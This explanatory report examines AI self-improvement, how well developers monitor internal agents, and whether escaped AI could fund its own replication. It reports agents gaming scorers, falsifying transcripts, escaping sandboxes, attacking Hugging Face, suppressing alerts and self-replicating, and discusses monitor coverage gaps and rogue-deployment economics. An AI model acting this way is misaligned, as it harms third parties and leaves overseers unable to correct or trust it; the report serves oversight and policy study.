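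One estimate of the productivity gain per point compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and gave engineers no clear benefit at the time, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It uses the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, well below the 15 per cent threshold. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become almost 12 times as productive.

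The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies to the work people do, which is only one part of research. Both points make the loop weaker than the 9 per cent figure suggests. But that figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold. If we put that into their formula and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which Anthropic's staff would already have passed. An estimate of 2.5-fold would raise it to 18 per cent. Their result is therefore only a rough calculation, which is also how they describe it.

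Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and says the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' formula similarly implies that the loop is about seven times too weak if the real gain over those 16 points was only 1.4-fold, the low end of what technical workers told METR in a survey. Much of the disagreement could therefore depend on how far we trust people's estimates of their own productivity. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with other technologies, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

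The loop could also be strong for a while and then stop. If training has two steps that cost the same and AI makes one almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, but it can't fall much further until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI is likely to be much better at some parts of the work than others.

They also think AI could improve much faster in fields where a computer can easily check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, than in others. This matters for a takeover because dealing with governments and armies takes political judgement, which is hard to test automatically. But it is easy to check whether a break-in worked, so hacking could be one of the abilities that improve fastest.

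Some newer claims are harder to assess. A personal blog post, *2027*, says that OpenAI, in its safety report of 17 November 2026, rated a new Astra model "High" for its ability to improve AI. It also quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Even if the post is accurate, neither the rating nor Brin's remark shows how much faster research has become.

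### Whether anyone outside the company would know

Faster AI progress on existing chips would leave few physical traces. Satellite images would show the same buildings and cooling equipment, and the company could keep its best model for its own research instead of releasing it. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting of how much research companies have automated, how much compute AI-directed experiments use, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas.

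California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months. But the law doesn't require them to report how fast their research is progressing. And if r is 2, software would improve a thousandfold in 99 days, so almost all of that improvement could happen between two reports.

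The European Union's AI Act mostly applies to models that companies put on the European market. Companies that sign its code of practice agree to assess serious risks, including loss of control. A model that a company builds and uses only for its own research could fall outside the Act.

Two American bills would go further. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would come closer to covering a speed-up, because it would require reports on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Read literally, that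 might leave out a model that accelerates research because staff told it to.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, want companies to publish much more about how they automate research, including how far they have got and which tasks AI can do. Most of this would be voluntary, but the law would cover risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections, and the documents that describe how a model should behave. They argue that openness used to be normal, since OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3 in 2020, and that rivals probably already know most of the general technical facts.

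Anthropic's index shows that voluntary publication can work, but a company can stop publishing when the numbers become alarming or commercially valuable, which is when outsiders would most need them. Whistleblower protections would help, because a company could hardly hide a large speed-up from its own researchers.

An AI trying to improve itself without the company's knowledge would have a harder time. Even 10,000 rogue agents, the most that Cotra imagines, would have only a small share of the company's computing power. If experiments are the bottleneck, they would fall far behind the company's official research. Taking part in that research would be a much better route, because the AI would need no extra chips and the company would welcome its progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents already have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and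 that a compromised agent could subtly influence later systems.

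## Whether developers notice when their own AI systems break the rules

A compromised research agent can do lasting harm only if its company fails to notice or stop it. Companies should be good at noticing, since the agents run on their machines and leave records of nearly everything they do. Two reviews in 2026 let outsiders see in detail how well companies monitor their agents. METR assessed four companies in the spring, and in the summer investigators reconstructed how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face.

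### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, and how hard it would then be to find and shut down. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out as they work. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. The report sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

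METR tested AI agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to its *Progress Report March* (2026), agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions more than 100 cheating solutions in METR's own tests. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. An agent might start a rogue deployment without seeking such power, since it could secretly launch other agents just to finish a difficult task.

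The companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes, though, and METR thinks that monitors reading them would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The most advanced models still had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so an AI with the same plan would have had to write it where a monitor could read it.

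METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months.

The assessment had some unusual conditions. Any company could leave unannounced until it approved the use of its unpublished information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. Companies could also remove or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to the risk. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. However, the public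 report did not need the companies' approval, unlike some of METR's earlier work.

METR's list of incidents seems to depend heavily on what companies chose to disclose. Of the 24 incidents METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's recent system cards (the reports that accompany new models). Anthropic probably dominates the list because it published more, not because its models behaved worse. The four companies together shared two incidents privately, both anonymously.

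METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, but by mid-November it had published only narrower studies of single companies.

### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

METR published its findings on 19 May. By then, OpenAI's agents had already been leaving one another messages for a week.

OpenAI gave its account in a technical report on 26 August. The agents worked in sandboxes, test environments cut off from the rest of the network, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal service. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files it couldn't reach and tried unsuccessfully to get out of its sandbox through this service. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and replied with notes of their own, and they began using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to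 reach the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym got administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the alert to the test and saw that the agents had turned the service into a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

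The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic crashed the service late on 4 July. The crash set off a second alert, and on 5 July the responders discovered how much control the agents had. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't realise that the message board existed or that communication between the agents mattered. The repairs therefore blocked particular routes but didn't address the agents' behaviour, and on 8 July agents found another way to leave messages and got back onto the internet.

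*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best independent account of the following days. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face to try to find out how the scorer worked.

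The break-in began on 11 July. Less than 13 hours after an agent first ran its own code on one of Hugging Face's machines, the agents had administrator access to several groups of the company's machines.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems led to a new investigation. A day later, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

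OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own agents, about 17 times as long as the agents had needed to get deep into Hugging Face's systems. The discovery began with an alert about other agents, whose activity OpenAI considers separate from the break-in. Without that alert, OpenAI might have learned of its agents' involvement from Hugging Face, which had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

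### Why the early alerts did not stop it

The monitoring tool raised an alert about hacking on 27 June, and people decided to let the run continue, which looks careless now. The alert was easy to dismiss because the agents were supposed to be hacking something as part of the test, so responders had to notice that they were breaking into the wrong target.

OpenAI also had evidence in the agents' written reasoning, where they were very open about cheating, but nobody was reading it at the time. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important. After the attack, the company promised more automated monitoring of agents' reasoning.

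The delay gave the agents extra time and also affected training. The internal model behind most of the attack had learned from training runs during the weeks when agents had an unofficial message board. When OpenAI later studied one of those runs, it found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, had risen sharply as training went on. Some agents had also earned rewards by getting round the limits of their tasks. If a company overlooks cheating during training, it can therefore end up training the next model to cheat.

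Material left behind by one group of agents could also help another, even if no agent survived from one test to the next. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found what the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access.

### How long other cases went unnoticed

Other organisations soon disclosed incidents of their own. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes how Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three occasions when its models had started hacking real organisations. A contractor, Irregular, had accidentally given the models internet access. OpenAI then disclosed that Irregular had made the same mistake with some OpenAI models, which had hacked a real target. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the tests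 behind Anthropic's cases date back to April.

Meta reported a similar incident in early August, according to UKTN's *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?*. The UK AI Security Institute lost control of models from Anthropic and OpenAI during its tests. In the most serious case, which involved invented human identities, an open-source project's maintainer recognised the agent's code as malicious and rejected it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

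| Case | When it happened | When somebody noticed | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: first message board | From 12 May | About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | About two weeks |
| OpenAI: control of the package service | From 26 June | Alert on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | A monitoring tool, then staff | One day, then nine days |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | The victim, then OpenAI | Up to five days, then nine days |
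| OpenAI: attack on its own cluster | 19 July | 19 July | A monitoring tool | Less than a day |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki | By 26 May | The public in early September | OpenAI, apparently months earlier | Over three months until the public knew |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic, in a review | Up to three or four months |
| Meta: outside system | Before August | By early August | Meta | Unclear |
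| UK AI Security Institute: malicious code | Before August | Before the code went into the project | The project's maintainer | Caught in time |

Automatic alerts were much faster than reviews of old records. But Anthropic announced its three cases only nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it probably had the necessary records all along and apparently reviewed them only because of OpenAI's disclosure.

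In the wiki case, the delay may have been in disclosure rather than detection. Techdirt reports that agents were posing as one of the wiki's administrators by 26 May, and the public learned about it only in September. If OpenAI knew months earlier, its monitoring may have worked while everyone outside the company, including other developers who might have had the same problem, remained unaware.

The OpenAI, Anthropic and British incidents don't all have the same cause, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating them as one problem will lead to the wrong fixes. A better checklist could keep a contractor from leaving a test connected to the internet. Agents that find new flaws in the software around them are a harder problem, because a checklist can't include flaws that nobody knows about.

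### California's lawsuit and the cases nobody has published

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

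If both figures are right, the public has heard of at most about a third of the cases. The company chose which ones to describe, so it is hard to draw conclusions from them. The larger figure also needs some caution because, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains, it counts cases that the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. "Loss of control" can mean anything from a brief visit to a forbidden website to an attack by 700 agents. One of the more serious allegations is that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

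The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's timeline largely supports this, although it doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. But in its August report, OpenAI says that its own monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July and that it then contacted Hugging Face. If the state's version is correct, OpenAI's monitoring failed even at the last stage.

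California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give "detailed information about the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and its new safeguards, in a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

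The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count violations very differently, and the state has also asked for court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those would give a company a much stronger reason to check its agents.

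### What checking costs and who is allowed to do it

The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack also used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and collected about 1,300 transcripts, each a very long record of what one agent did and how it reasoned. They took no fee. The credits come to roughly $300 per transcript, including the cost of experiments.

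At that rate, examining 20,000 agents equally closely would cost $6 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the $700 million estimated for a training run the size of Grok 4's, so a leading company could easily afford to investigate a test like ExploitGym in detail. It couldn't examine every agent it runs this closely, but routine monitoring costs much less per agent.

Oversight of AI systems is limited more by people's attention than by money. Three researchers couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they left much of the reading to AI, which they couldn't fully trust. With more money, they could have run more AI analysis, but people would still have had to check it.

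OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The signs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July and the company's handling of the incident were out of scope. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and it allowed the investigators to quote no more than 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

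Because of these limits, the independent report contains little about why OpenAI failed to notice sooner. The history of missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI, which had some reason to make its response look good. The embarrassing details, such as the decision to let the run continue, are therefore probably the most reliable parts.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test the company's internal monitoring. The researchers estimated that the system could monitor only 75 to 94 per cent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. They also found flaws that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified this.

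The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The researchers weren't free to reveal where it made redactions.

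Other checks were even more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had only the company's internal report to use. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the review's conclusions didn't change. Anthropic was less open about METR's study of how much AI had accelerated the company's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow that acceleration.

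Companies have a legitimate reason for some of their restrictions on outside evaluators, since an evaluator who has seen their methods could take them to a competitor. But companies also choose which evaluators get access. Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator", an outsider with access similar to an employee's, is the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should hold such a job while doing other significant business with the company. METR avoids that conflict but still depends on companies inviting it, and a reader commented under its spring report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

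A company can learn a lot from a report that the public never sees, and OpenAI was presumably better protected after reading all 61 pages. Secrecy is more dangerous when a company learns about a problem and decides to accept it, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, because nobody outside the company knows enough to object.

### Whether the lapses would give a takeover enough time

The most worrying thing about OpenAI's record is how little the agents did to avoid being noticed. They used a message board in several separate tests and training runs over nearly eight weeks before the company took the service offline, and then went back to work for almost two more weeks. They had no plan to hide from people for that long, and in the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, even when they tampered with their own records, they were only trying to fool the automated scorer. An AI that was trying to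 evade its developers could presumably have lasted longer.

It is unclear how much of the record is intact. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two may have examined different logs. If an agent could alter the logs that monitors use, additional monitoring would be much less useful.

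The milder view is that OpenAI had switched off many of its safeguards to measure what its models could do. In experiments after the attack, OpenAI found its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record OpenAI tested. These are the company's own preliminary results, from experiments it designed when it already knew what to look for. Still, they fit the fact that the OpenAI, Anthropic and British incidents all happened in tests, not in ordinary commercial use.

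This is good news for customers but less relevant to a takeover that begins inside an AI company, which is where Cotra expects one to begin. Developers will keep testing models with their safeguards off, because otherwise they can't find out how dangerous the models are. During such a test, only the isolation of the environment contains the model, and that isolation failed in July.

The known incidents mostly ended by themselves, so they aren't evidence that anyone could have stopped them. The attack on Hugging Face died down on 12 July, a week before the alert that led OpenAI to find out what had happened, because many of the agents' runs had ended and the break-in had produced little that would help them trick the scorer. Anthropic seems to have found its cases only when it looked back at old tests. Optimists can't draw reassurance from the fact that people found every known case, because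 that is true by definition.

However, short runs are a protection, because a takeover would need agents that keep working for months. The long delays in the table measure how late people learned about incidents that were often already over. Nobody has found a group of agents that worked secretly for months without a break, and the agents of July 2026 did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers.

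A long-lived group of rogue agents would also have many more chances to set off an alert. Suppose a monitor checks 85 per cent of all agent traffic and flags only one in ten of the bad actions it checks. Each bad action then has an 8.5 per cent chance of setting off an alert, and the chance that 50 of them all go unnoticed is about 1 per cent (0.915⁵⁰). Even a poor monitor should therefore catch a busy group eventually, if the group's bad actions are scattered at random through the traffic.

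Agents that could find the unmonitored 15 per cent and stay there would never set off an alert. METR's most favourable estimate still leaves out 6 per cent, which in a data centre running 600,000 copies would be 36,000 copies if the traffic were evenly spread. The largest foothold Cotra imagines is 10,000. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. METR had expected this to be very hard for the models of early spring.

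METR's main conclusion, that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, has held up better. Once OpenAI investigated seriously, on 19 July, it needed about a day to link its agents to Hugging Face. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down 311 of the storage areas the agents had used for messages.

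But the July agents were a fairly easy target, and the clean-up still took longer than OpenAI first thought. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that ran on the family of models behind the attack. They later found another version, which few people were using, and turned it off on 29 July.

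## Whether an AI could pay for itself outside its developer's control

OpenAI was able to turn off the models behind the Hugging Face attack because it owned the computers they ran on. The policy writer Dean Ball, on his blog Hyperdimensional, calls those agents rogue but not sovereign. They acted without anyone's approval, but they didn't copy their weights or look for other computers, so as a last resort somebody could have found the right machines and unplugged them.

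Ball thinks that agents no one can unplug are inevitable, and that they will pay for their own computing. Copying most software costs almost nothing, but every running copy of a large language model needs chips and electricity. He considers this the only limit on AI replication that people don't have to impose. How serious the problem becomes therefore depends largely on whether an escaped AI could earn more than it spends.

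### What an escaped AI would need

An escaped AI would need its weights, chips that can run them, an income, and places to run where nobody shuts it down. It would need to get the weights only once, through theft or a release by the developer, but it would have to keep paying for the chips.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR considered whether agents could meet these needs and multiply. It found no decisive barrier, though it gave the threat lower priority than others. Some of these needs have since become easier to meet. Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, some services sell AI computing for cryptocurrency, and OpenAI's agents have shown that they can take over another company's servers.

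Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses tools, while a person supplies the computing and accounts | End the program or cancel its credentials |
| 2 | Earns enough to cover its costs | Shut down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3 | Starts copies on new machines faster than people remove them | Remove copies faster than it replaces them |
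| 4 | Also changes its methods and code when conditions change | No single company or administrator could do it |

The agents of July 2026 were at level 1 in this scheme because OpenAI paid for everything, even though they were extremely good at hacking. An agent could reach level 4 without being rogue. Qu and colleagues focus on agents that keep the goal their developer gave them, such as making money, and change only how they pursue it. Such an agent might keep obeying an owner who had lost interest or died.

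### The budget of one machine

Suppose an AI rents a machine with eight chips at $2.50 per chip per hour. The machine costs $20 an hour, $14,600 a month or about $175,000 a year. The $2.50 rate is an assumption, set a little above the $2 used for training runs because a small customer would probably pay more.

The rent depends heavily on the model's size. The examples below assume one byte per weight and 80 gigabytes of memory per chip.

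| Chips | What they could run | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model with 50 billion weights | $2.50 | $22,000 |
| 8 | A model with half a trillion weights | $20 | $175,000 |
| 16 | A model with a trillion weights | $40 | $350,000 |
| 64 | A model with four trillion weights | $160 | $1.4 million |
| 2,000 | Sable after its escape | $5,000 | $44 million |

The rent would be high for a single worker to cover, but each machine can run many copies of the AI at once. The 16-chip machine could run between 7 and 48, depending on how much working memory each copy needed. If every copy had paid work day and night, each would have to earn between 83 cents and $5.70 an hour to cover the rent, which is less than most people in rich countries earn.

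Rent isn't the only cost, either. For Qu and colleagues, an agent breaks even when

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud services + transaction fees + retries.

The last item is the computing that the agent wastes on failed attempts. It could be the largest item for an agent that fails often, and optimistic accounts of how cheap AI has become rarely include it.

### When a population of machines would grow

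An AI that covers its costs can still die out if people keep shutting down its machines. Qu and colleagues therefore also require a level 3 agent to start new copies faster than others remove them.

A simple model combines this condition with the budget. Suppose an AI has 100 machines with eight chips each. It pays each month's rent in advance and spends everything it earns on machines for the next month. If somebody shuts down a machine, it earns nothing that month. When each surviving machine earns R dollars a month and people shut down a share s of the machines, the population changes every month by a factor of

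(1 − s) × R ÷ 14,600.

The table gives the number of machines after a year.

| Monthly income per surviving machine | Nobody shuts any down | 10% shut down each month | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $15,000 | 138 | 39 | 4 | 0 |
| $20,000 | 4,400 | 1,200 | 138 | 1 |
| $30,000 | 570,000 | 160,000 | 18,000 | 138 |

The largest figure is impossible in practice. Those machines would contain 4.5 million chips, more than a fifth of the world's frontier AI chips, and the AI would need an income of about $200 billion a year to run them. It would run out of customers, victims or chips to rent long before it reached that size. The smaller figures are more useful because they show how small a change could turn growth into extinction. At $15,000 a month, a machine makes a small profit, but losing one machine in ten each month would still shrink the population.

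Defenders can therefore stop the growth without finding every machine. If each machine earns $20,000 a month, they would have to shut down 27 per cent of them every month. At $30,000, they would have to shut down 51 per cent. They would have to keep doing this, because a population that earns $20,000 per machine and loses 10 per cent of its machines each month still grows by 23 per cent a month. At that rate, it would recover in 11 months from a raid that removed nine tenths of it.

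The model makes two assumptions that favour the AI. The first is that the AI earns as much with each new machine as with the last. The second is that shutdowns are independent, whereas a cloud company that learned to recognise the AI might remove all the copies on its servers on the same day.

An AI that stole its computing power would pay no rent but would probably lose machines more often. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within about five days. If other victims were equally quick, the AI would have to replace its stolen machines about six times a month. Machines whose owners never check for intruders would last much longer, but few of them are likely to contain eight expensive AI chips.

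### What agents have earned so far

There is little public evidence on earnings. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's claim that an agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would pay for ten hours on the eight-chip machine. They also cite a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that its M2.5 model could run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. A week at that price costs $168, which $200 would cover. The income and running-cost figures come from different systems, and the running-cost figure leaves out most other costs, but together they suggest that an agent that is cheap to run may already be close to breaking even on low-paid work.

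Agents did badly at more demanding work, succeeding at 2.5 per cent of the whole freelance projects, such as architectural designs, in the Remote Labor Index. If each finished project paid $200, an agent would earn an average of $5 per attempt, enough to run one copy on the 16-chip machine for between about 50 minutes and six hours. Clients would also get tired of an agent that failed 39 times out of 40. These results date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. A success rate of 25 per cent would raise average earnings to $50 per attempt, so better models could quickly improve the budget even if rents did not fall.

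Some agents have made much more by attracting speculators. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, became a crypto millionaire, according to a BBC article that Qu and colleagues cite. A million dollars would pay for almost six years on the eight-chip machine. The agents of Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, raise money by issuing their own digital tokens and can create successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls the agents' balance of income and spending a "digital metabolism" and cites a study in which some of the agents survived and others died out.

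This sort of income probably wouldn't support a large population of AIs. People may buy a token because they enjoy the idea of an AI that supports itself, and that idea would be much less novel by the thousandth AI. Qu and colleagues say that most of these systems depend on this one source of money, so they could lose it if a platform changes its rules.

Conway was the most explicit attempt to build a self-supporting agent. Its developers launched an agent called the Automaton in February 2026 and claimed it was the first AI to earn its own existence, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026). The project's creator, Sigil, gave it the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Its claimed sources of income included trade, online content and sales.

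There seems to be no public record of what Conway's agents earned. Sigil also wrote that he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud, the service that hosts the agents, which suggests demand. An agent that pays him for hosting may be financially independent, but he can still shut it down. Conway is better evidence that people want to build sovereign agents than that such agents can cover their own costs.

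ROME, a model linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, reportedly took computing power during its training to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME as a model for long tasks such as software development, which learned by running commands in sandboxes and seeing the results. If the report about mining is right, ROME had found a way to turn computing into money, but its developer was paying for the chips and the power, so the case doesn't show that an escaped copy could cover its costs by mining. If mining on AI chips earned more than their rent, their owners would presumably mine with them instead of renting them out.

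### Copying itself and having a reason to

Some researchers have tested whether an AI can replicate itself if someone else provides the hardware. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent installing a complete working copy of itself, including its weights and the software that runs them, on other machines without human supervision.

Fudan University researchers reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves without human help. In some cases, a system copied itself elsewhere without explicit instructions or made plans to survive a shutdown command. More capable models tended to be better at self-replication.

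The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was more cautious. In the third quarter of 2025, it tested five leading models on RepliBench, its benchmark of the separate skills involved in self-replication, such as obtaining compute. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says several of the skills were improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the increases as fast. Both can be true, since an agent may improve quickly on simplified tasks and still fail when a real cloud company investigates its account.

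These results are old by the standards of AI, and agents have since attacked real companies. But being able to copy itself doesn't help an AI much if it can't pay for the copies. Each extra machine adds $20 an hour to its costs, so an AI that copied itself before finding enough work would run out of money sooner.

An AI would also need a reason to copy itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) acknowledges that current systems may not have a lasting motive to do so, although some have tried in controlled tests. The lack of such a motive may be why the Hugging Face agents stayed where they were. They were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI was already paying for as much computing as the test allowed.

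In a November 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Ben Hayum of CNAS discusses how such a motive could arise. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian news report, he gives three possibilities: somebody could tell an agent to survive, its task could be so long or difficult that it never ends, or it could conclude that staying in existence is the best way to finish its task. None of these requires consciousness or a fear of death. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a test in which the task is an ordinary one. An agent has to keep a service running while an automatic process regularly shuts parts of it down to save resources, and it might copy itself simply to do the job.

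Like Ball, Hayum doesn't consider the summer's agents sovereign. He calls them "persistent". Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) summarises his larger concern as agents that never stop.

An AI may not need to escape. Ball says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they believe mathematics can't be dangerous. Governments may also pay to develop some of the abilities such agents would need. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* describes leaked plans for agents that would copy themselves through enemy networks and then self-destruct. Such a weapon wouldn't need an income, but one that failed to self-destruct would already be able to spread.

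### Whether identity checks would stop it

At the end of 2025, models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks of banks and cloud companies. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* says AISI had seen models pass these checks increasingly often in controlled tests.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent may not need a bank. Whoever holds the cryptographic key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and some sellers of AI services and cloud computing accept cryptocurrency. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* adds that secure hardware can let an agent create and keep its own keys, so even the person who launched it can't read them. In such a system, nobody has to approve the agent's payments.

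However, the chips' owners can still switch them off, regardless of what the software is designed to guarantee. Qu and colleagues accept that cloud companies and governments can make sovereign agents rarer. They claim only that central control can't rule such agents out, because an agent could spread across many providers and countries.

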